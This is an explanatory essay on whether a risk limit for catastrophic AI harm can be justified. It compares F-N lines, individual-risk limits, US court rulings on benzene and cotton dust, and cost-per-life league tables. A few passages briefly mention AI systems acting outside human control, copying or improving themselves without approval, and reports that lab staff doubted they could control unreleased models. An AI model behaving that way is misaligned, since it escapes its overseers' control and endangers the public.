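# Can an AI risk limit be defended when existing risk regulation is inconsistent?

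## What a risk limit is and why AI lacks an agreed one

A risk limit is the highest acceptable probability of a particular harm, such as an airliner crash. Regulators have set widely differing levels of acceptable risk for aircraft, nuclear power, medicines and food. AI has no agreed limit, although governments and developers have begun to plan for AI harms as large as the worst industrial disasters or larger, such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help, cyberattacks on infrastructure, or AI systems acting outside human control.

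One of the best-known limits comes from civil aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, convert this into one catastrophe per 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. The rule specifies a harm, a probability and a unit of exposure, so an engineer can check a design against it. Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, are less specific. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper said that some of these laws define a critical incident or risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition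 sets how large a harm must be to count, but not how probable it may become before anyone has to stop.

### The basic terms

Risk tolerance is the highest probability of a stated harm, over a stated period, that a decision-maker will accept. The FAA chose and published its tolerance, but many tolerances are only implied by the risk that a decision-maker's practice leaves in place. Suppose a road authority leaves a mountain bend without a barrier, and one driver dies there every ten years on average. The authority has an implied tolerance of one death a decade, even if no official ever chose that figure or wrote it down.

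A decision about the bend also implies a monetary value for preventing a death. If a $2 million barrier would last fifty years and prevent all five expected deaths, it would cost $400,000 per life saved. An authority that knows this and still refuses the barrier has valued preventing each death at less than $400,000. Policy analysts make this valuation explicit with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount they assign to preventing one expected death, which is about $10 million in the United States. The VSL reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the worth of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that VSL, preventing the five expected deaths at the bend is worth $50 million, far more than the barrier's $2 million cost.

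Individual risk is the yearly probability that a given exposed person dies from a hazard, such as one in 100,000 for someone who lives at the fence of a chemical plant. Societal risk is the yearly probability of a single event that kills many people, such as one in 10,000 for an explosion at the plant that kills 200. A hazard can be low on one measure and high on the other, and with AI the difference can be very large. For example, in a world of eight billion people, an event with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a billion adds an average of one in eight million to each person's yearly risk of death. Most people wouldn't bother to avoid a risk that small, but the expected toll is a thousand deaths a year, and the event would be the worst in history.

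Regulators often write limits on societal risk as an F-N line. N is a number of deaths, F is the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people, and the line marks the highest frequency allowed at each N. A common form is F(N) = C / Nᵃ, where C sets the height of the line and a its steepness. Suppose the line allows an event killing ten or more people once in 1,000 years. With a = 1, it allows an event killing 1,000 or more once in 100,000 years; with a = 2, once in 10 million years. The choice of a involves a moral judgement. At a = 1, the line allows accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people to contribute as many expected deaths each year as accidents that kill between 1,000 and 10,000. A steeper line reflects an extra aversion to large accidents, beyond the number of deaths expected from them.

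Marginal risk, a term used mostly in discussions of AI, is the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. If models already on the internet give an attacker most of the help that a new model would, the new model's marginal risk is small, however dangerous all the models may be together.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Writers on AI policy usually speak of thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a predefined point above which extra safeguards become necessary, and sorts thresholds by what has to be measured. The risk and capability examples below are invented, but the compute example comes from a real law.

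| Type | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | A release may not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by more than one percentage point |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, paired with the safeguards this calls for | A model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen needs strict safeguards against misuse before release |
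| Training compute threshold | The number of computing operations used to train a model | The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk |

Some authors add red lines, which are abilities they consider unacceptable whatever the safeguards, such as an AI system copying or improving itself without human approval.

Compute is easy to count but is a poor indicator of harm. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that nobody should judge a risk unacceptable from compute alone. Capability is more closely related to harm, and developers can test for it. But anyone who decides that a capability is too dangerous to release without safeguards has already judged, at least roughly, how likely and how bad the harm would be, and that judgement is a risk threshold even if it is unstated.

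Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they state directly how much risk is too much, but harder to apply because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. They therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and make most decisions by capability. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds as a stand-in for tolerable risk and measure them against inconsistent baselines, while other industries ground tolerable risk in explicit methods. Developers have adopted capability thresholds, which they can test in a laboratory, but mostly lack the risk thresholds that were supposed to underlie them.

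### Three ways to find the number

Koessler and colleagues describe three methods by which regulators in other industries have arrived at a limit.

The oldest idea among them is to observe which risks people already accept. An analyst picks an everyday activity such as driving, works out how often it kills people, and requires that the new hazard kill no more often. The approach owes much to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a critique of current AI governance, takes the question "How safe is safe enough?" from his work and notes his view that people's acceptance of a risk is inseparable from how they perceive and evaluate it. The main objection to the method follows from that view. Drivers choose to drive, benefit from it, and have a fair idea of the danger. Someone killed in an attack that an AI model made possible may have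 had no say in its release and no use for the model, so it is hard to see why the risk drivers accept should set the limit for the risk imposed on that person.

Copying is simpler. The regulator takes a figure from another industry or country and applies it to the new hazard. The existing figure then serves as an anchor, meaning the reason for setting the new limit at that level. Copying still requires judgment, because the figure comes in units chosen for its original use. The aviation standard of one failure per billion hours, applied to a single AI service running day and night, would allow a catastrophe about every 114,000 years. If a thousand copies of the service are counted separately, the same standard would allow one about every 114 years. The aviation rule does not specify which count is right, and it does not cover a catastrophe that kills far more people than an aircraft can hold.

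In cost-benefit analysis, the analyst estimates how many deaths a tighter limit would prevent, multiplies that by the value of a statistical life (VSL), and keeps tightening the limit until the next step would cost more in compliance than it saves. Of the three methods, only this one justifies the limit from the hazard itself. It is also the most demanding, because it requires a probability for an event that has never happened and a monetary value for deaths on a scale at which a VSL derived from small personal risks may mean very little.

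According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators copied their risk limits from other regulators. If so, agreement between two industries' limits may reflect one earlier decision rather than two independent ones. This claim is not yet strong evidence, though, because it summarizes regulatory practice in a paper about AI, and the histories of individual limits would be a better test. It also seems at odds with a report on AI risk thresholds by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. That report looked at nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its potential for harm. Both could be right, since an agency can weigh benefits in a general way and still copy the number itself from another regulator.

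### The debate since 2024

The paper by Koessler and colleagues appeared in June 2024, just after an AI summit in Seoul at which 27 nations and the European Union signed a ministerial statement and 16 developers signed a set of safety commitments. Researchers have published more since then but have not settled on a method. That autumn, Schuett, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, and his colleagues asked a panel of experts to rate their agreement with the options on a scale from −2 to 2. About 130 people answered the questions on justification. Expert opinion scored 0.63 as a basis for risk thresholds, limits from other safety-critical industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59, which are too close for the order to mean anything. The risks people accept in everyday life scored −0.02. The panel agreed more strongly, at 0.82, that limits from other industries may not apply to AI, so some experts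 apparently favoured borrowing those limits while doubting that it would work.

Among those who lean towards copying limits from other industries, Campos and colleagues go furthest. They write that regulators should, in principle, set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, but that any significant departure from other industries' norms "must be justified and documented", for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants a different number is sensible if other industries share a norm. But if their limits differ widely, the rule has no fixed starting point, and a developer could comply by choosing an industry with a lenient limit.

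Others doubt the comparison with other industries. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveys precedents from several sectors and concludes that there is "no one-size-fits-all approach". Under the heading "Beware the analogy", OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a session of the AI Action Summit attended by people from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI developers and officials. Participants pointed out that frontier systems change constantly, have a short record of incidents, and serve so many purposes that their risks are hard to estimate. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. That reply is stronger against the objection about novelty than the one about generality, since a reactor does one job in one place.

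*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) addresses a more modest problem, the failure rate society should accept from AI in high-risk uses such as clinical triage or collision avoidance. It reports that even for these uses, no major jurisdiction has publicly set an acceptable rate. Some of these uses have neither an accident record from which to derive a rate nor a social consensus on one, so the paper calls for public deliberation to create that consensus. The accident record for catastrophes is even thinner. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still described intolerable-risk thresholds for AI as an emerging area.

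### The problem with borrowed numbers

Existing risk limits differ, and some of the differences may come only from the wording of a statute and the politics of the year it passed. If so, a regulator who copies one of these figures for AI is basing the limit on a historical accident, and another regulator could just as justifiably copy a figure many times stricter or looser. Some people conclude that no existing figure can justify any limit on catastrophic risk from AI.

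Those who accept some or all of this reasoning can choose from several replacements. Economists use decision analysis, which weighs the expected gains from AI against the chance of losing everything. Some philosophers would derive a limit from duties to future generations. Others propose asking the public, by survey or through organised deliberation. A precautionary ceiling is a fixed upper limit on catastrophic risk that no expected benefit can raise. Levelling up removes the inconsistency by applying the strictest existing standard to the new hazard. The duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) requires whoever creates the risk to keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, so it needs no single numerical limit. Lawyers call this test gross disproportion. It deliberately favours safety, because a measure that costs somewhat more than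 its benefit is still compulsory.

### Why the choice cannot wait

AI companies keep releasing models, so if they wait for philosophers and regulators to agree on how to set a risk limit, they accept whatever risk comes with each release in the meantime. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies already accept some level of risk implicitly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the safety policies that developers publish, gave one developer a score of 4 percent on setting a risk tolerance. It urged the company to state the tolerance it currently uses, since the company "nonetheless will operate with one".

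A developer's decisions can reveal such a tolerance. Suppose a developer releases one model after its staff put the chance of a mass-casualty attack at one in 10,000, and holds back another after they put it at one in 100. If risk decided both cases, the company's tolerance lies between those figures, whatever its policy document contains. If the staff made no estimate, the release still carried some risk, but nobody, including the developer, knows how much.

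In November 2026 Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying a report by Axios, described employees at OpenAI and Anthropic who doubted that their companies could control their most capable unreleased models. Some of these employees wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said it might slow or hold back releases even at a commercial cost, but that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. That same week Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported that the United Nations was urging countries to work towards a common framework.

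*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies, each with its own thresholds. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that companies "are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough". It would have federal agencies publish a common hazard scale within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories, with required safeguards for each level. Agencies would then make these decisions instead of companies, but they would have to decide, and justify, how much risk may remain at each level once the safeguards are in place.

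## Risk limits compared across industries and traced to their laws

An agency deciding how much AI risk may remain after safeguards would probably begin by looking at what regulators of other hazards allow. One of the fullest accounts of those limits is Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), which draws on a literature search that ran from August 2018 to November 2019. The US Federal Railroad Administration commissioned it because it had to decide whether trains could safely carry liquefied natural gas, a cargo with almost no accident record on rails.

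The search found written limits from authorities in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland, Hong Kong, Brazil and Australia, among others. It also found limits from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American body that writes a standard for gas terminals. Most of the limits apply to chemical plants, gas terminals and routes for dangerous goods, so the list represents industrial safety rules better than regulation in general. The list also doesn't show whether limits are enforced, so a strict limit that nobody enforces looks better on it than a loose one that inspectors check every year.

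### Accidents that kill many people

Authorities usually limit the risk of large accidents with an F-N line, and many draw two. Risks above the upper line are unacceptable, and risks below the lower line are small enough to ignore. Between the two, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

Koessler and colleagues compared these lines at one point, an accident that kills 1,000 people, and reported that the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The higher figure is a British limit for communities near roads, railways and ports that handle dangerous goods, and the lower is a Swiss limit for hazardous sites and road tunnels. The British figure seems to be ten times too high. The Sandia review gives the formula for Britain's lower line, below which risks are ignored, as 10⁻⁴/N, or one in ten million for 1,000 deaths.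 That would make the spread 10,000-fold rather than 100,000-fold. The upper lines, above which risks are forbidden, do differ by a factor of 100,000, at one in 10,000 for Britain and one in a billion for Switzerland. At 1,000 deaths, Britain therefore ignores a risk 100 times larger than the one Switzerland forbids.

Some of this gap comes from differences in units. The Swiss apply their limit to each 100-metre section of a tunnel, so a ten-kilometre tunnel with every section at the upper limit could have a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, the level Britain treats as negligible for a community. The Dutch transport limit applies to each kilometre, so a 100-kilometre route at the limit throughout would reach one in a million, the same as the NFPA's upper limit for an entire gas terminal. Sandia National Laboratories advised the railway regulator against limits of this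 kind because dividing risk by distance can make a long route look safer than a short one even when both would kill the same number of people.

British limits also vary with scale. *General Knowledge* (Rose, Flamberg and colleagues, 2016), a study of risk tolerance for the US pipeline regulator, reports that in 2008 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set one limit for a single industrial site and another, ten times looser, for several sites together. For a single site, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. The table below compares only the upper limits. Its single-site British row assumes that the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, as in the British transport rule.

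| Rule | What it covers | Limit for 10 or more deaths, per year | Limit for 1,000 or more deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport | A community near a route or port | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Britain, HSE | One industrial site | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| NFPA (US) | One gas terminal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Hong Kong | One hazardous site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
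| Flanders (Belgium) | One site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands, transport | One kilometre of route | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands, sites | One site | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Switzerland | One site or 100 metres of tunnel | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Comparing single sites with single sites reduces the largest gap from 100,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The remaining gap has two causes. The Dutch limit starts lower, so at ten deaths it is already a hundred times stricter than the British one. It also falls with the square of the number of deaths, while the British limit falls in proportion to the number itself. The gap therefore grows in proportion to the size of the accident, reaching 10,000-fold at 1,000 deaths. For a fire that might kill twenty people, the two limits are within a few hundredfold of each other, which a regulator might call a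 difference of national style. Extending the lines to much larger disasters widens the gap further.

Comparing the British and Dutch upper limits probably makes Britain look more tolerant than it is. British law still requires the operator of a site just under the upper limit to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Dutch environmental law lets the government set absolute limits, so the limit itself has to provide most of the protection. This difference narrows the gap in practice, though nobody can say by how much.

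The limits in the table may not be independent of one another. According to Rose and colleagues, Britain and the Netherlands pioneered numerical limits on individual and societal risk, and most of the other countries they reviewed adapted one of the two sets with slight changes. This is better evidence for Koessler and colleagues' claim that regulators copy one another, because Rose and colleagues went through the criteria country by country.

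The railway study itself copied its recommended upper limit for a whole route, 10⁻³/N, from the NFPA's limit for gas terminals. The reviewers defended the choice because a committee of experts had agreed on it and because it sits in the middle of the range. The experts' agreement is a reason to use the limit, but its place in the range depends on which countries the search happened to find.

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* compared seven member states and found significant differences in both their risk criteria and their methods of applying them. Some industries have no numerical limit to compare. Southern California Edison's *Joint Survey Report Regarding Risk Tolerance Approaches* (2026), which four California utilities filed with their state regulator in July 2026, surveyed nine industries and found that regulators often set a baseline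 and leave companies to add their own limits. Even the FAA, which has a one-in-a-billion rule for aircraft design, requires airlines to run a safety management system but lets each airline define acceptable risk in its daily operations. The report also makes the broader claim that regulators care more about rare disasters than about average losses, which deserves some caution because California is considering whether to set a risk tolerance for the utilities.

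### The risk to one person

Limits on individual risk look much more uniform. Koessler and colleagues note that many regulators use the same figure, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death. Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* reproduces an analysis by John Mueller and Mark Stewart, who find general agreement among several developed countries that a yearly risk above one in 10,000, or perhaps one in 100,000, is unacceptable and that a risk below one in a million or one in two million is acceptable.

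The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because regulators use the same figure for different purposes. Britain and the IMO require no further action below a risk of one in a million, and they set the maximum for a member of the public at one in 10,000. The Netherlands sets the maximum at one in a million, so the limit for a person living beside a Dutch plant is a hundred times stricter than for a person living beside a British one.

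Different units can also make unequal limits look the same. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use one in a million over a lifetime for some cancer risks, while the Dutch ceiling is one in a million a year. Spread over seventy years, the US limit is about one in 70 million a year, which is seventy times stricter than the Dutch ceiling and the strictest single limit in the Sandia review. The loosest, for the boundary of new industrial sites in Queensland, is one in 20,000 a year, about 3,500 times higher.

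Much of that range depends on who bears the risk. New South Wales allows a hazardous plant to impose a yearly risk of one in two million on a hospital or school, one in a million on homes, one in 200,000 on shops and offices, and one in 20,000 on other industrial land. The limits for a single plant differ a hundredfold because patients cannot flee and factory workers chose to be there. Britain's limit for workers, one in 1,000 a year, is ten times its limit for the public.

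The best-known loose limit is NASA's. For commercial flights that carry astronauts to the International Space Station, the agency requires that the chance of losing the crew be no worse than one in 270 per mission, including the months the spacecraft spends docked. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a compilation of safety limits from many fields, lists American rules for commercial launches that limit the risk to the most endangered member of the public to one in a million per launch, which is some 3,700 times stricter. The gap is easier to justify than people suggest when they cite such pairs to show that society's tolerances make no sense, because astronauts are volunteers with long training and a full account of the danger. An astronaut who flew once every four years at NASA's limit would run an average risk of about one in 1,080 a year, close to what Britain tolerates for workers in its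 most dangerous trades, such as deep-sea fishing. NASA's limit and Britain's are therefore nearly consistent when both are expressed as annual risks to workers.

The inconsistency in nuclear power is harder to explain away, because the harm and the unit are the same in each country. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare the accepted yearly frequency of serious damage to a reactor's core, which is one in 10,000 per reactor in the United States and one in 100,000 in France. Finland, Canada and Russia use the French figure, and Japan uses the American one. The figures do not have equal force, however, since the American one is an objective and the French one is a legal limit.

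The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has explained how it set one of its risk goals. It decided in the 1980s that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that Americans already faced. That risk was then about one in 2,000 a year, so the goal became one in two million a year. Readers can inspect this argument, though they may still ask why the Commission chose 0.1 percent and not 1 percent.

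Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt argue that people usually take more care over deaths they can predict than over the same expected number of deaths from an unlikely event. This tendency may explain part of the remaining spread. Statisticians can forecast deaths from steady carcinogen emissions fairly well, and American limits on those emissions are stricter per year than most limits on accidents. If the tendency has shaped the accident limits, then applying them to a rare AI catastrophe would also give too little weight to an unlikely event.

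Comparing limits can show a regulator that Britain and the Netherlands differ, but not whether the Dutch are too cautious. Models can estimate a risk, but they can't determine whether it is acceptable. A Sandia National Laboratories review states that "The acceptability of an absolute level of risk is a subjective judgement." DNV's *Risk criteria*, guidance from a consultancy that has compared criteria for the European Maritime Safety Agency, likewise treats the limit as an organisation's own judgement, which technical advice can guide but not determine.

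### An event that kills eight billion people

The limits differ most at the scale that worries people about AI. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, everyone would bear the same risk, so an individual limit of one in a million a year would allow the event a yearly probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶). An individual limit does not reflect that all the deaths would come at once.

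The NFPA and Hong Kong limit the yearly probability of an accident that kills N people to 10⁻³/N. For eight billion deaths, that is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, or once in eight trillion years. For nuclear plants, the Netherlands allows a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵ for an accident that kills ten people, and a probability n² times smaller for n times as many deaths. Eight billion is 800 million times ten, so the limit is 10⁻⁵ divided by the square of 800 million, or about 1.6 × 10⁻²³. The Dutch limit for chemical sites, 10⁻³/N², gives the same result. A limit of 10⁻⁶ a year regardless of the number of deaths would be more than sixty quadrillion times the Dutch limit. Hong Kong and Flanders forbid any accident that kills more than 1,000 people, so their rules, read literally, would allow no probability at all.

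Nobody wrote these rules for an event that could kill all eight billion people. The people who drew the lines had one plant and its neighbours in mind, and several of the lines stop at 1,000 or 10,000 deaths. Eight billion deaths is at least 800,000 times beyond where those lines stop. The individual limit fits no better, because it protects the few people who live near a hazard and assumes that most people live elsewhere. No engineer could show that a machine meets a limit of 10⁻²³, because the chance of an error in the calculation would be far greater than 10⁻²³.

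The example shows that the main choice in setting an AI limit is whether to divide by N or by N², rather than supplying three candidate limits. That choice changes the limit by a factor of ten for a ten-death accident, which planners can accept. For eight billion deaths it changes the limit by a factor of eight billion, and the borrowed height of the line hardly matters by comparison.

### Why American limits differ

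The criteria lists seldom include an authority's reasons for choosing its level. American court records are more helpful because companies, unions and campaigners regularly sue agencies over their limits, and judges then have to decide what the statute lets the agency do.

The most important of these disputes concerned benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, cut the permitted concentration in air from ten parts per million to one. OSHA's policy was to treat no exposure to a carcinogen as safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that a "safe" workplace need not be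 free of risk, and that OSHA must find a "significant risk" before it regulates. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had given the agency a choice that Congress should have made itself.

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water could not be significant, but that if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person "might well consider the risk significant". He left OSHA to judge the risks in between, and added that the test was no "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA nevertheless turned his one-in-a-thousand example into its benchmark for significance, measured over a working lifetime, and the figure has shaped American workplace rules for decades.

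*American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981) addressed how far OSHA must go after finding a significant risk. The case concerned cotton dust, which causes the disabling lung disease byssinosis. The textile companies argued that OSHA had to show that the benefits of its limit justified the costs. The Court disagreed because the statute requires OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible", and feasible means capable of being done. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had already weighed cost against health and had put health first unless protection was unachievable.

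A feasibility test protects workers more than a cost-benefit test would when controls are expensive but possible. However, it leaves in place whatever risk the industry cannot remove, which can be large. By OSHA's own data, nearly 13 percent of yarn-making workers exposed at the new cotton dust limit would still show at least early signs of the disease. When OSHA reissued the benzene limit of one part per million in 1987, this time with a risk assessment, it estimated that about ten in every 1,000 workers exposed at that level for a whole career would die of leukaemia because of it. That is ten times the benchmark for significance. The National Academies have described OSHA's usual goals as one expected effect in 10,000 to one in a million. The one-in-a-hundred risk of leukaemia is an implied tolerance, since it is what remained after feasible controls and nobody at OSHA chose it as the right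 level.

For outdoor air, the Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set national standards for common pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". When the EPA tightened its standards for ozone and fine particles in 1997, industry groups argued that it should have considered the cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets these standards. Justice Scalia reasoned that Congress had expressly told the EPA to consider cost in many other parts of the Act, and would not have hidden so important a power in vague phrases here. The ruling gave no figure for how much risk is too much, and Justice Breyer, in a separate opinion, stressed that the Act does not demand a world free of risk.

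A different section of the same Act, covering hazardous pollutants such as benzene, led to an explicit number. In a 1987 case about vinyl chloride, the federal appeals court in Washington told the EPA to decide first what level of risk is acceptable, without considering cost. The EPA could then consider cost and technology when adding the "ample margin of safety" that the Act required. In 1988 the EPA proposed four ways to decide what risk was acceptable for benzene: judge each industry separately, cap the yearly number of cancer cases, or limit the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk to either one in 10,000 or one in a million. In its final rule of 1989, it presumed that a lifetime risk of about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person was acceptable, and then aimed to bring as many people as possible below one in a million.

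Two agencies regulated the same chemical to prevent the same disease, but the remaining lifetime risk was about one in a hundred for workers and one in 10,000 for neighbours. Some of that difference comes from who bears the risk, since workers are paid and neighbours are not. The rest comes from the statutes. The one covering workers allows limits only as strict as industry can meet, while the one covering neighbours requires the agency to decide what risk is acceptable before it considers cost.

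This only partly supports the view that existing limits are historical accidents. Congress had reasons, though debatable ones, for including cost in one law and leaving it out of another. The numbers have less justification. The EPA's four options for benzene were all presented as satisfying the same words in the same Act, yet the two numerical limits on individual risk differed by a factor of a hundred.

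Congress has sometimes set the limit at zero. The Delaney clause, which it added to food law in 1958 and extended to colourings in 1960, bans additives that cause cancer in people or animals. In the 1980s the FDA approved Orange No. 17, a dye that caused tumours in animals, for use in cosmetics and drugs because the agency's highest estimate of the lifetime risk was one in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the same Washington court that had just let the EPA decide what risk was acceptable ruled that the FDA could not make an exception, however small the risk.

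*It's a question of balance* (Ochert, 2000) reports that around 1990 Congress considered an air pollution bill that would have immediately shut down any factory that added a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. John Graham, an American risk analyst, was appalled, and pointed out that a newborn American has a four-in-a-million chance of being killed by a falling aeroplane. The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments kept the one-in-a-million figure, but as a trigger for review. If an industry still exceeds it after installing the required controls, the EPA must consider whether to tighten them, using the two-step method from its benzene rule.

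## Studies of the cost per life saved, and the dispute over consistency

John Graham, who objected to closing factories over a one-in-a-million cancer risk, had been studying since about 1980 what American safety measures cost for each death they prevent. His studies compare hazards by that cost instead of by probability. If one agency makes companies spend $10 million to prevent a death while another turns down a measure that would prevent one for $100,000, their decisions imply very different tolerances for risk, whatever limits they publish. These studies became the best-known evidence that risk regulation is incoherent, and drew a detailed rebuttal.

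### How a league table is built

Analysts call a ranking of measures by cost per life saved a league table. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office that reviews major federal regulations, describes the method in *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health*. The analyst adds up what a measure costs everyone who pays for it, subtracts any savings, and divides the net cost by the number of deaths prevented. Many analysts instead divide by the years of life the measure adds, called life-years, because a safety rule can only postpone a death.

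Suppose a rule costs manufacturers $50 million a year, saves $10 million in hospital bills and prevents 20 deaths. Its net cost is $40 million, or $2 million per life saved. The cost per life-year is $50,000 if the people it saves gain 40 years each, and $200,000 if they gain ten.

Analysts also discount future costs and life-years, counting them for less by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. OMB reports that analysts generally agree on using the same rate for costs and health, though they disagree on whether it should be 3 percent, 7 percent or something in between. If health had the lower rate, a regulator could always improve a rule's ratio of cost to health benefit by delaying it.

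Estimates of the cost per life saved can be very uncertain. OMB could only put the cost of an EPA rule on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water between less than zero and infinity per life-year, because the rule might add 5,130 life-years annually or none. A safeguard against an AI catastrophe would be even harder to rank by cost per life saved, since it might prevent no deaths or many millions.

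### What the tables found

Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, drew 57 pairs of policies from 35 studies of health and safety programmes. Each pair usually consisted of an existing rule and a stricter alternative. For each pair, they calculated the cost of every additional life the alternative would save. The median was $64,000 for highway safety, $2.6 million for the EPA and $12.1 million for OSHA, the workplace regulator. Thirteen of the alternatives paid for themselves even without counting the lives saved.

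Graham and Vaupel also found that the value placed on a life rarely affected whether a measure was worth adopting. Two economic reviews had put the plausible range between $170,000 and $3 million, and the costs of only 11 of the 57 measures fell inside it. For the other 46, any value in the range led to the same decision. Graham and Vaupel called their study "rough hewn" and warned that policymakers might have good reasons to spend more to prevent some deaths, such as those that are especially painful or that follow from exposure the victims did not choose.

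Fourteen years later, Tammy Tengs, Graham and other colleagues published a much larger collection. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) gathered cost estimates for 587 measures from published economic analyses. It counted anything that lowers the chance of premature death in a given group of people, including vaccinations and exercise programmes as well as laws. The median measure cost $42,000 per life-year saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury reduction and $2.8 million for toxin control, about 150 times the figure for medicine. Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion per life-year.

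OMB had published its own league table with the 1992 budget, ranking 50 regulations that cost from several hundred thousand dollars to billions of dollars per life saved. About a decade later it compared ten rules from 1995 to 2000, and all except the disinfection rule fell within a much narrower range. Training forklift drivers paid for itself, protecting car passengers from head injuries cost a little over $50,000 per life-year, and limiting workers' exposure to the solvent methylene chloride cost $1.16 million. The ten are not a random sample, because OMB needed rules whose analyses contained enough numbers to calculate a ratio.

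Safety rules cost less per life saved than rules on toxic substances in all of these comparisons. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tables rely heavily on agencies' own analyses from overlapping years and probably include some of the same analyses.

### The estimate of 60,000 lives

In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tengs and Graham followed up the 1995 list with a study of what the country could gain by spending the same money differently. Tengs explained the study to a wider audience in a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a think tank.

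They had national figures for 185 of the 587 measures. They asked experts what share of the intended people received each measure, then multiplied that share by the cost of reaching all of them to estimate current spending. For example, screening all black newborns for sickle cell disease would cost $226,876 a year. Hospitals screened about 80 percent of them, so current spending was about $181,500. Together the 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 life-years.

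Tengs and Graham then ranked the measures by cost per life-year and reallocated the same $21.4 billion, funding those with the lowest cost first until the money ran out. This would save 1.23 million life-years, about twice as many as before, and the last measure funded would cost about $600,000 per life-year. They estimated the gain at 60,200 lives a year. Alternatively, the country could save the same number of lives as before and spend $31.1 billion less. The saving can exceed the original spending only because many neglected measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save more money than they cost.

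The NCPA report gives examples of what the rearrangement would involve.

| Measure | Cost per life-year | How far Tengs counted it as in use |
|---|---|---|
| Advising pregnant smokers to quit | Saves money | 80 percent of pregnant smokers |
| Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease | $236 | 80 percent of newborns |
| Banning asbestos in brake blocks | $29,000 | Fully |
| Heart transplants | $158,000 | Just over half of patients who need one |
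| Seat belts on school buses | $2.8 million | 3 percent of buses |
| Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants | $5.4 million | Fully |
| Controlling benzene from waste operations | $19 million | Adopted |

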